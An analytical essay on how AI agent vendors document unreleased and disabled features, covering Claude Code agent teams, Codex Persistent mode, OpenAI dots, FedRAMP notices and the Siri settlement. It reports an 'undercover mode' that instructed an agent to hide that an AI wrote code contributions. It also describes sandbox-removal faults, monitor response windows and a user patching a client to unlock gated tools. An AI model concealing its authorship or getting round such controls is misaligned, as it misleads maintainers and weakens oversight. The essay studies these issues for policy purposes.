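This would take an enormous amount of work, though. Claude Code went from version 2.1.19 on 23 January 2026 to 2.1.198 on 1 July, an increase of 179 in 159 days. OpenAI's most thorough evaluations can include outside experts and laboratory studies in biology, which nobody could repeat every day. Vendors can also change server-side flags between versions, and different users may have different combinations.

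Delaying an update can itself be unsafe. If Anthropic had needed to complete a full assessment before every update, users would have waited longer for the March fix that stopped teammates from starting their own teammates.

Monitoring a feature after release reduces the need for tests beforehand, but it also takes computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring training, testing and other uses of its models with tools needed roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A large team of agents could do considerable damage during that hour.

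Most proposals scale testing to the size of the change. OpenAI already separates automated evaluations, which it can run often, from "deep dives" with experts, which its Safety Advisory Group can request if the automated results leave doubts. Similarly, OpenAI's lighter-touch evaluations under the Frontier Governance Framework are meant to show whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report.

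Fixed intervals deal better with gradual change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, includes the old version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, with its six-month limit. That limit would have caught a series of small harness improvements even if none seemed important alone. It would have been slow to catch a single large improvement, such as a jump from one agent to a hundred, so a vendor would also need a trigger for sudden changes.

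Such a trigger would work best if it didn't depend on the vendor's opinion of what is "significant". A vendor could commit to running an automated test whenever the number of agents or tokens that one request can use rises tenfold. Outsiders could check at least part of this from the product's documentation. The trigger would miss some important changes, such as Claude Code's switch to automatic approval of teammates' plans, which added no agents. A vendor would therefore also have to list the controls its last assessment relied on, and test again before weakening or removing any of them. Both commitments would have to apply to the settings in use as well as to new versions, because a server-side flag can raise a limit from ten agents to a hundred without an update.

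## What vendors disclose about unreleased and disabled features

Outsiders can check commitments like these only if they can find out when a vendor has raised a limit or weakened a control. That information is scattered across labels, manuals, release notes, system cards, announcements and, for some products, public source code. Vendors write each for a different purpose, and none is a list of what a vendor has built but not released.

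### What the labels promise

Anthropic labels features that may still change "research preview" or "experimental", but users can't tell from either label what will happen to a feature. Auto mode went from research preview to being the default mode, Anthropic withdrew Ultraplan, and agent teams carried both labels and stayed off by default.

OpenAI labels Codex features on a scale from "under development" to "stable", but uses different labels elsewhere. *Notes de la versió* (2026), the Catalan edition of OpenAI's release notes, marks entries as generally available or, for functions OpenAI is about to retire, as "sunset". On 13 November, OpenAI marked ChatGPT Wallet as generally available. Wallet lets an agent pay for a purchase after the user has checked the details and approved it with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI was still rolling it out gradually, and only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers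 in the United States with an eligible card. The label evidently means that OpenAI treats the function as a regular product, not that most customers can use it.

A vendor can also label the same kind of feature differently in different products. OpenAI (2026) lists multi-agent work, in which the model can hand parts of a request to subagents, as a beta feature of GPT-6.1 Sol in the API. In Codex, OpenAI had called its subagent feature stable since March. Another edition of the notes, OpenAI's *Cathetan rilis* (2026), records a public beta of the Agents API on 10 September. This API lets developers build agents on a Codex harness that OpenAI runs, so they can get a mature harness through a service that is still in beta.

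Google and Microsoft sell much of their AI through cloud services, where a feature's release label can change what the company owes the customer. Google Cloud has long used "preview" for features that customers can test, often with limited support, and "generally available" for those it considers ready for production. Google has also labeled some Gemini models "experimental", with no guarantee that they will ever become stable models. Microsoft's terms for Azure previews exclude them from its usual reliability promises and allow Microsoft to change or withdraw them.

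These definitions all describe support and maturity, so customers can't tell from a label whether the vendor is worried about crashes, costs or damage. A feature's manual page, if it has one, is more useful. Anthropic's page on agent teams lists specific faults, such as teammates that fail to mark tasks as completed. But a vendor normally writes a manual page only once it wants people to use the feature.

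### What changelogs record

A changelog lists the changes in each version, including small updates that a vendor would never announce. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's notes, shows how much the summary at the top can leave out. For version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, OpenAI described three new features and a handful of fixes, then listed 48 individual code changes. One entry, "Resolve saved Daybreak choices for each subagent turn", suggests that subagents now take account of a setting connected with the Daybreak programme, but a reader can't tell from it what a subagent may do as a result.

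People often learn that a control was broken only when the vendor announces the repair. In version 0.165.0, OpenAI stopped queued messages between agents from restarting work after the user interrupted it. In version 0.170.0, it fixed a fault that removed sandbox restrictions from some conversations started by other conversations. Both faults affected a user's ability to contain an agent. OpenAI's notes don't give the date each fault appeared or the number of sessions it affected.

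Changes in defaults are harder to spot, because a vendor can present them as improvements. An update to the Codex app on 31 October let users who reopened it after a crash or exit choose whether to resume an interrupted chat or keep it paused. The version dated 10 November automatically resumed interrupted chats that had been active in the past 24 hours and belonged to the same account. OpenAI listed this as a new feature, but it also meant that an agent someone had stopped by closing the app could restart without their confirmation.

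OpenAI dated some entries earlier than the changes they describe. The entry for the 31 October change is dated 29 October, and the entry for a change on 8 November is dated 5 November. OpenAI gave no details for some versions, such as 0.167.1, or for the update that changed the default model.

### System cards and the AI Agent Index

A system card has much more information about risk than a changelog, but it usually describes a model at the time of its release. Vendors sometimes revise a card, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. However, a vendor that switches on a new harness function for an existing model might not publish a card for that function.

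*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined how vendors document agents as products. The researchers chose 30 prominent agents and collected 45 items of information on each from public material and correspondence with the developers. These items included the agent's capabilities, its autonomy, how users can control it, and how the developer tests it for safety.

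The 2025 AI Agent Index found a system card written specifically for the agent in only four of 30 cases. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these developers may have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing the results, but an outsider can't distinguish that from not testing at all.

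The index describes agents as customers could get them and has no category for disabled or unreleased functions. A vendor could therefore document its product well by the index's standards and still ship dozens of hidden functions. The entries also date from the end of 2025, before kieranklaassen found the team function in Claude Code. With little extra work, a similar survey could ask whether the vendor lists its experimental flags and whether it announces changes it makes from its own server.

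### Announcements in stages

Vendors also announce features that most customers can't use yet. OpenAI did this on 29 September 2026 with "dots", personal agents that keep working after the user leaves the chat. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI gradually released dots to customers on three of its more expensive plans in certain countries.

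*Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the same day that users would soon be able to control several dots. This gave the public notice of a multi-agent feature before its release, which Anthropic never did for agent teams. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots were now on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise.

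Readers of announcements like these learn what a function is for and who gets it next, but much less about why the vendor was ready for the next stage. The December post illustrates the wider release with examples, such as a dot that detects a lower price for a television and starts a refund request once the user agrees. A company whose staff have just received proactive agents would also want to know how often dots acted wrongly during the first two months.

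### Persistent mode in the public code of Codex

On 27 August, a month before OpenAI announced dots, WIRED reported that the company was developing a similar function, a "Persistent mode" for Codex. WIRED based its report on changes to the product's public code. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) quotes the article at length and links to one of the code changes, so readers could check the report.

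The mode appeared in the menu where users choose Codex's reasoning effort, meaning how much time and computing power the model may spend on a request. The menu described it as "continue working until put to sleep". A separate file held instructions, under the name "proactivity", telling the agent that its work wasn't finished when it had answered the user's request and that it should create follow-up tasks for itself. It could use what it knew about the user to choose these tasks and could continue them across sessions. It also had a tool for messaging the user unprompted, which it was to use sparingly.

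*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, a blog post based on the instructions themselves, describes how the agent was meant to proceed:

1. The agent finishes the user's request. If the program then calls the model again without a new message from the user, the model looks for useful follow-up work.
2. Before it goes to sleep, the agent writes down its goal, the current state of the work, the condition for being finished and the time of its next check. It can then pick up the work even if its context has been cleared in the meantime.
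3. It wakes after one to three minutes if something is likely to happen soon, and waits longer if progress is slow.
4. If nothing has changed, it goes back to sleep. Waking up is not in itself a reason to send the user a message.
5. If the next step would change something outside the scope the user has authorised, the agent stops and asks.

The post illustrates this with a hypothetical example. A user asks Codex to fix a test that fails intermittently. Codex fixes it and leaves itself an instruction to check whether the project's full test suite passes on a shared server. When it later finds that the tests have failed, it reads the logs, sees that a network problem caused the failure, and waits. Once the tests pass, Codex tells the user and mentions two similar faults in the same file. It doesn't fix them because the user asked only about the first.

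Existing background functions leave more decisions to the user than Persistent mode would. With a scheduled task, the user decides when the agent runs and what it does. With functions such as Codex's `/goal`, the agent sets its own pace, but the user defines the end point. In Persistent mode, the model would choose its next task and when to start it.

According to *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, the mode didn't change Codex's sandbox, its approval settings or the list of folders it could write to. The harness enforces these limits whatever the model does. The rule that persistence doesn't widen the agent's authority was an instruction to the model, which is a weaker limit, as OpenAI had learned from its long-horizon model. For a user who has set Codex to run most actions without asking, more of the protection would depend on the model following that instruction, and the public code doesn't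 show how reliably it would.

Codex 0.150.0 stopped accepting standing instructions from projects that the user hadn't marked as trusted. Without this restriction, someone could have put follow-up tasks into a downloaded project, and an agent that looks for more to do might have carried them out while nobody was watching.

### "Always-on" headlines

Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* described the mode as "24/7 bot operation". The Spanish technology site Hipertextual went further with its headline, *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros* ("OpenAI develops an AI that works alone for whole days") (Miranda, 2026).

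The code supports part of this. The mode had no built-in end, so an agent could in principle continue for days, though it would spend much of that time asleep. For tasks where the user had asked for monitoring, the instructions forbade the agent to stop early by itself. The blog post found no separate process that ran constantly and no dedicated cloud machine, so, as with Kairos, the work would probably stop when the user's laptop did, unless OpenAI also put the mode into its cloud version.

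The agent would choose tasks and work on the user's own files unsupervised, within the existing permissions, but it was supposed to get approval before changing anything outside the user's system. This distinction matters to programmers because a bad edit to a local file is usually easy to reverse, while a bad change to a live website may not be.

The calmer description can also mislead. An agent that checks its work every one to three minutes would wake between 160 and 480 times in an eight-hour night, and each check uses tokens. Waiting longer when progress is slow would reduce the number of checks, but the model decides when to do that. Gizmodo suggested that the reasoning-effort menu was probably meant to prevent excessive token use overnight. But WIRED called Persistent mode one of the most computationally intensive settings in that menu, so choosing it would raise the limit on the agent's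 work, and the user would need some other cap on spending.

### What became of Persistent mode

*Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* repeats a statement from press coverage in which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing the mode but said there were "no immediate plans to launch it". Gizmodo had asked OpenAI for comment but had received no answer when it published its article.

The code suggested the same. The mode was missing from that week's stable version, 0.150.1, and appeared only in early builds of the next one. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* adds that Codex's requests to OpenAI's servers still marked this level of effort as disabled. The post concludes that no real user had ever tried the mode. That may be true of customers, but if OpenAI was testing it, some of its staff had presumably used it.

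The same post attributes the delay partly to unsettled billing and partly to weak results in tests of proactive agents. In one benchmark, the best model correctly judged whether to step in to help only 64.4% of the time. OpenAI had also retired ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing the model compiled on its own initiative, on 17 June after nine months. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but the post cites no statement from OpenAI linking them to Persistent mode.

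Version 0.151.0 of Codex came out two days after WIRED's report. *Codex CLI v0.151.0* (2026) doesn't list Persistent mode among the main changes, and the release notes that Releasebot collected between 27 October and 18 November don't mention it either. These omissions are good evidence that OpenAI hadn't launched the mode publicly, but weaker evidence that it hadn't shipped any code for it, because some of those versions were listed without details.

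Meanwhile, OpenAI was making it easier for Codex to continue interrupted work. Version 0.166.0 let users reopen an inactive session by sending it a message, and in November the app began to resume interrupted chats. Persistent mode would need such functions, but they are also useful without it.

Dots are the closest thing to a release of Persistent mode. Like that mode, they keep working when the user is away and look for ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI announced them 33 days after WIRED's article. According to WIRED, the proactivity instructions were in a part of Codex that its versions share, not only in the terminal program, so OpenAI may have intended them for other products. But OpenAI hasn't said that dots use Persistent mode. A dot also has its own cloud computer, while the Codex mode would have worked within the user's existing setup.

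If the two are separate, the spokesperson's answer was accurate, because the question was about one mode in Codex. But it did little to help anyone predict OpenAI's next product, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI wouldn't offer an always-on agent soon.

### Open development and closed programs

Outsiders had much better evidence when they discovered Persistent mode than when they discovered Claude Code's team function. Codex's code contained the agent's instructions in plain English, including the limits on what it could do, so readers could check exaggerated headlines against the code and correct them. In January, outsiders had only fragments of Claude Code's scrambled program, and nobody could check whether it limited the size of a team until Anthropic published a manual.

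Openness also lets people follow a feature over time. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has since changed or deleted the proactivity instructions, but they can't determine the same for Kairos by searching Claude Code's public program.

OpenAI published the code for Persistent mode but didn't announce the feature, and the public heard of it because a journalist went looking. The change that Slashdot links to is number 40799, and by 18 November the numbers in OpenAI's notes had passed 61,000. GitHub numbers bug reports in the same sequence, so not all of the 20,000 or so entries in between are code changes, but few people could have read even those that are.

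OpenAI also decides what goes into the public project and when, and it can keep the code for a hosted service such as dots on its servers. The only clue to how the server handled Persistent mode was the word "disabled" in Codex's requests, and OpenAI could have changed the server's response without changing the public code.

When the vendor of a closed program doesn't announce an unreleased feature, outsiders learn about it only if somebody finds it, as happened with Claude Code's team function. A vendor that stays silent isn't always hiding something, since most unfinished code doesn't interest customers. But without disclosure, outsiders can't tell a harmless experiment from a major change in what an agent can do.

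### Claude Code's undercover mode

Undercover mode, revealed in the March leak, was meant to keep internal information, such as the codenames of unreleased models, out of the descriptions Claude Code wrote for staff contributions to public projects. In this mode, the agent also had instructions to leave out signs that an AI had done the work.

The mode would have removed one more source of clues about unreleased work. Developers may let an agent write the descriptions of their code changes, and an agent that has seen internal files could easily name an unreleased model. Any company would want to prevent that, and employees who write such descriptions themselves are expected to keep the same secrets.

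Hiding that an AI wrote a contribution is harder to justify than hiding a codename. Maintainers of public projects decide how carefully to check each contribution, and some projects restrict AI-written code or require contributors to declare it. Maintainers can't apply such a rule if they don't know that an agent wrote the change. Confidentiality doesn't require hiding this, because an agent can omit a codename and still be identified as an AI.

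In the mode's defence, a human employee submits the contribution and answers for it, and the maintainers can judge the code on its quality. Claude Code normally names Claude as a co-author of a change, but customers could also hide Claude's part by switching this off. However, those customers make the choice for their own work, whereas Anthropic, which sells the agent, had written concealment into its instructions for staff.

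Anthropic's statement to the press about the leak didn't address undercover mode. The leaked code can't show how many contributions staff made with the mode on, or whether any broke a project's rules. Maintainers would have trouble finding out, because if the mode worked properly, those contributions would look like any others.

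## The case for and against disclosing unreleased features

Most hidden functions, unlike undercover mode, are just unfinished work. Security specialists can still treat a function that users don't know about as a weakness, even if nobody intended harm.

### Hidden functionality as a software weakness

The research organisation MITRE maintains a public catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Its entry on "Hidden Functionality", MITRE's *CWE-912*, applies to a function that meets three conditions:

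- The vendor hasn't documented it.
- It isn't part of the product's specification.
- Users and administrators have no obvious way to reach it.

The category includes malicious code, hidden games and shortcuts that developers leave in to make maintenance easier. MITRE explains that even a harmless extra function adds to a product's attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to interfere. In one example, a manufacturer builds a secret access feature into a device so that it can analyse failures. Attackers copy the device's code, work out how to trigger the feature and use it to read the memory and run their own programs.

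Claude Code's team function clearly met the first and third conditions in January 2026. The second is harder to judge because Anthropic publishes no full specification of the program. The function fitted the definition if "specification" means what the vendor tells customers the product does, but it may not have if the term includes internal design documents. Once Anthropic released and documented the function, it was no longer hidden in this sense.

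Other held-back features fit less well. If Anthropic's build tool deleted the code for Kairos, the public program didn't contain that function. GPT-6 Astra can write exploits. OpenAI blocks this ability for most customers, but has documented it and offers a way to apply for access.

A weakness in the catalogue isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and MITRE wants careful review before anyone applies this category to a real vulnerability. The user who patched Claude Code to reach the team tools changed a program on his own computer, so he gained no power over anyone else. A hidden agent function would be much more dangerous if an attacker could turn it on from outside, for example through the settings of a downloaded project.

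MITRE advises removing the device's hidden features that attackers can reach, protecting the remaining ones with cryptography and documenting every interface. Deleting disabled code from the public build follows the first part. The January gate fell short of the second part because the program that enforced it ran on the user's machine. But MITRE's catalogue is a reference work, and vendors have no duty to follow it.

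### Advance notice to government customers

Government buyers can impose stronger rules. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, requires providers to report significant changes. It has defined these as changes "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", a definition quoted in its *Significant Changes*.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules. Providers have been able to adopt them since July, and those with existing certifications must follow them from 1 January 2027, with grace periods.

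| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and small improvements | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Within 10 business days after the provider finishes |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects agency data in a new way | 30 and 10 business days before the provider starts, and again afterwards |

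A change to the certification class itself requires a new assessment.

Suppose a provider already sells agencies a coding agent and then switches on agent teams. If the additional agents use the same model and the same data, the provider could call the change adaptive, and agencies might hear about it two weeks after it is complete. If administrators have to write new permission rules, or if the agent teams change the service's risks, the provider should treat the change as transformative.

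Agencies would then get the initial plans, including any likely security effects, about six weeks ahead and the final plans about two weeks ahead. The provider would report again after finishing the change and after checking it, and would have 30 business days to update its user guides. If these rules had applied to agent teams, released on 5 February 2026, and had classed the release as a transformative change, Anthropic would have had to give notice in late December, about a month before kieranklaassen found the code.

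The provider chooses the category, but it must explain the choice in its notice and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. In an emergency, it can make the change first and send the notices later.

These rules cover changes to a service, not everything a provider has built. A provider could argue that a disabled function has no substantial effect on security, so it needs no notice until someone plans to enable it. FedRAMP also deliberately leaves most decisions to providers. It argued in a draft of the rules, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, that certification already gives providers authority to make most changes in their customers' interest without asking first.

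### Apple's personalised Siri

Apple got into trouble for disclosing features too early. In June 2024 it previewed a version of Siri that could use personal information from a user's apps, understand what was on the screen and take actions in apps. According to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026), Apple showed a user asking Siri about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri finding the details in emails and messages.

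Apple advertised these functions with the iPhone 16 that autumn, including in a television commercial. It delayed them in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews US advertising, published its findings on Apple in April 2025. Apple's website displayed "Available Now" above descriptions of several AI functions that reached users only between October 2024 and March 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025). Apple had added footnotes, but the reviewers found that they weren't clear enough or close enough to the claim.

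The new Siri functions appeared under the same heading. The reviewers didn't rule on the claims about them because Apple had permanently withdrawn its demonstration video. Apple disagreed with the findings about functions that had since become available, but promised to follow the recommendations.

Such recommendations aren't legally binding, but lawyers for iPhone buyers quoted them in a class action for false advertising. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge provisionally approved the settlement and made no finding on whether Apple had broken the law (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 17 July 2026).

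AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives 21 December 2026 as the deadline for claims. The court had scheduled the final hearing for September 2027 but brought it forward to 24 February 2027, according to PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected*. Apple can't start paying claims until the court gives final approval.

Each valid claim should bring $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people apply. According to Loeb & Loeb's law firm analysis *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a consumer survey by the buyers' lawyers suggested that the Siri marketing had added 5.5% to an average price of about $1,110. That put the loss at about $61 per phone, or $2.26 billion for the 37 million phones covered. The settlement is about 11% of that total. Even before legal fees, it could pay $25 for only 10 million phones, so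 the $25 payment depends on most owners not claiming.

In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, the software developer Tsai (2026) doubts that $25 is much consolation to someone who bought a phone costing $800 or more for features that never arrived. He also sees no easy alternative. Letting buyers return their phones months later would help little, since most would no longer have their old ones.

Apple began rolling out the new assistant, now called Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the preview (Apple, 2026). It was still labelled a beta and initially worked only in English, according to Digital Trends' *iOS 27 is now rolling out with Siri AI* (2026).

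Apple also faces a lawsuit from investors, led by South Korea's National Pension Service. The investors allege that Apple barely had a working prototype in June 2024 and used video mock-ups of technology that didn't exist, according to *Apple, Inc*, a summary of the case by the law firm Kessler Topaz. Apple replies that there is no proof it knew at the time that the work would take longer than expected, according to CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, and by August both sides had finished their written arguments on that request.

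### Why the law treats promises and silence differently

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) is still the basis for cases about AI. According to a legal outline from NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual-property lawyers, an advertisement is deceptive if a false claim or an omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision to buy or use the product.

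Apple's advertisements could lead a buyer to expect the new Siri and pay more for a phone because of it. Anthropic's silence about agent teams in January created no such expectation. Customers got the product Anthropic had described, along with some code they couldn't use. The deception rule protects buyers' decisions, so it gives them no general right to know what else a company is working on.

Not disclosing a feature can be deceptive if it makes another statement misleading. If a vendor advertised that its agent always asks before deleting a file, but didn't mention that the company could turn this check off from its own server, the omission could matter to a buyer. A hidden function could also be an unfair practice if it caused serious harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid. Frontier AI laws add some reporting duties, but these depend on the risks of powerful models, not on whether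 a product contains a disabled function.

The FTC has brought or settled more than a dozen AI cases since late 2024, by Loeb & Loeb's count. In one, it accused Air AI of falsely claiming that its product could replace human customer-service staff on its own. The case settled in March 2026 with an $18 million judgment and may be the first consumer-protection case about deceptive claims for AI agents.

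Loeb & Loeb advises companies not to market a function until their product and legal teams confirm that it works as described, unless they say clearly when it will be available. This is sensible advice, but it also shows that the law encourages vendors to stay silent, because saying nothing is usually much less risky than announcing an unfinished agent function and facing a possible lawsuit if it is late.

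It is also unclear whether releasing a promised function later removes the liability. Apple cited an earlier case in which a software update ended a customer's claim against Hewlett-Packard. Because Apple settled, no court decided whether the same argument would work for Siri.

### Arguments for disclosure

**Customers have to prepare.** FedRAMP wants agencies to know about changes so they can understand the expected risk and decide whether to keep authorising a service. A company that approved a coding agent when it worked alone also needs to know before the vendor enables teams of agents. An administrator may need to set a spending limit, review the commands staff have pre-approved and decide whether to block the feature.

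One objection is that customers don't need to prepare for a function that stays off. A list of all 89 build-time flags reported in Claude Code would mostly waste an administrator's time. Customers' need to prepare therefore justifies notice of planned changes more than disclosure of all unfinished work. It justifies earlier disclosure only if someone other than the administrator, such as the vendor or the author of a downloaded project, could turn the function on without warning.

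**Outside experts can find problems earlier.** OpenAI made this argument for its staged release of GPT-2. AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra revealed behaviour that OpenAI's own tests hadn't shown. An outside team could also have tested whether Claude Code's teammates received their messages and obeyed the ban on nested teams.

However, those experts needed access to the system, which a public announcement alone wouldn't have given them. A vendor can arrange such tests confidentially. The results may also become outdated, since Anthropic changed important parts of agent teams even after release.

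**Disclosure gives governments time to respond.** Officials who know only about public products may first hear of a dangerous internal system when something goes wrong, as the public did in the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. California's requirement that large AI developers report on catastrophic risks from internal use reflects this argument.

Early information can also mislead officials. A government that had begun writing rules for Kairos in March would still have no product of that name to apply them to. Officials would learn more from a report on what a function can do, who uses it and what tests it has passed than from a list of codenames.

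### Arguments against disclosure

**Competitors could copy the idea.** The developer of Claude Flow accused Anthropic of copying his public project. A company that spends months on a new way to coordinate agents could lose its lead if it had to describe the design before release.

This argument is stronger the more a vendor has to reveal. Competitors would learn little from a sentence such as "several agents can work on one task and message each other", because developers already use many such systems. The prompts, code and test results would be much more useful to them. OpenAI develops Codex in public, including functions it hasn't launched, so early disclosure evidently doesn't prevent commercial development. But OpenAI chose which parts to publish, and a disclosure rule might not give vendors that choice.

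One argument against disclosing unreleased features is that vendors' plans change. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in May 2025 that the personalised Siri was "taking a bit longer than we thought", CNA reported, and Anthropic withdrew Ultraplan. If vendors had to announce every prototype, customers might plan around features that never appear, and developers might hesitate to abandon a bad idea.

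A vendor can avoid most of these problems by describing a feature's current state without predicting its release. "Built, disabled and in use by some staff" can be true even if the feature never ships. The vendor would need to keep the description up to date, though, or it would soon be as unreliable as a missed release date.

**Early promises mislead buyers.** The Siri case is good evidence for this, but it involved advertisements that encouraged people to buy a phone. An entry in a technical register would make no promise and could state that no release was planned. Vendors might still worry that customers would miss that statement, because Apple's footnotes didn't correct the impression its headline gave, and some news headlines exaggerated Codex's Persistent mode.

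**Details could help attackers.** If a vendor published the name of a disabled function and the check that controls it, attackers would have less work. But in MITRE's example, the attackers find the secret feature by studying the device themselves. Outsiders found and enabled Claude Code's team function in a similar way. Secrecy does little to protect a function whose code is already on customers' computers. The case for secrecy is stronger for code that runs only on the vendor's servers, and for unrepaired flaws. Even in those cases, a vendor can describe the function's purpose without explaining how to reach it.

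### Four intermediate proposals

Vendors can disclose some information about unreleased features without publishing everything. FedRAMP's rules already contain versions of three ways to do this: records that officials can inspect, notice before a major change, and updated documentation afterwards. A public list of disabled high-risk functions would go further.

| Proposal | Information disclosed | Who gets it | Main cost |
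|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | Disabled and staff-only functions, with test results | A regulator or auditor | Expert staff, and no way for the public to check |
| Public list of disabled high-risk functions | The existence, purpose and status of a few functions | Everyone, including competitors and attackers | Lost secrecy and misleading publicity |
| Notice before a default changes | A change the vendor has decided to make | Customers, and possibly the public | A delay before the change |
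| Publication after release | How the vendor built, tested and enabled a function | Everyone | Little, but customers can't prepare |

A **confidential report** is the best option for functions that only staff use, because it can include details that would be risky to publish. A regulator could have learned about Claude Code's team function before release without Anthropic's competitors finding out. But the regulator needs the power to ask further questions and people who can understand the report. FedRAMP's lighter version costs less, but providers keep the records themselves and hand them over only if someone asks.

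An auditor could examine the code and run the function instead of relying on the vendor's description, but this helps only if the auditor is independent of the vendor. Loeb & Loeb describes a case in which the FTC accused Evolv, a maker of AI security scanners, of hiding its role in designing a third party's test report and of removing negative information from it.

It is hard to decide what belongs on a public list. A vendor could include disabled functions that let an agent start work without a request, create other agents, spend money or skip an approval. Kairos and the January team function would qualify, but the virtual pet Buddy would not. A public list makes most sense for code already on customers' machines, where competitors and attackers can look for it anyway. A confidential report is better for functions that exist only on a vendor's servers.

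**Notice before a default changes** would help customers most for the least loss of secrecy, since the vendor has already decided to make the change public. It would have covered Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the usual starting mode, but not agent teams, which are still off by default. The rule would also need to cover major new options and the removal of controls, such as the lead's review of teammates' plans.

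Requiring six weeks' notice for every update would be impractical for a product that changes almost daily. Exemptions like FedRAMP's for routine work and emergencies could limit the burden. A vendor could then repair a broken safety control immediately but would have to warn customers before deliberately removing one.

Publishing details after release has the fewest drawbacks for the vendor, which no longer has to keep the feature a surprise. The vendor could disclose when the feature first worked, how long staff used it, how it was tested and what faults were found. Researchers could then measure how long development took. Customers would get the information too late to prepare for the release, but they could use it to decide whether to keep the feature on.

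Such records would also leave out features that were never released, so they would make vendors' plans look more successful than they were. A vendor could publish its abandoned features too, but it would have to decide when a project like Kairos had been abandoned.
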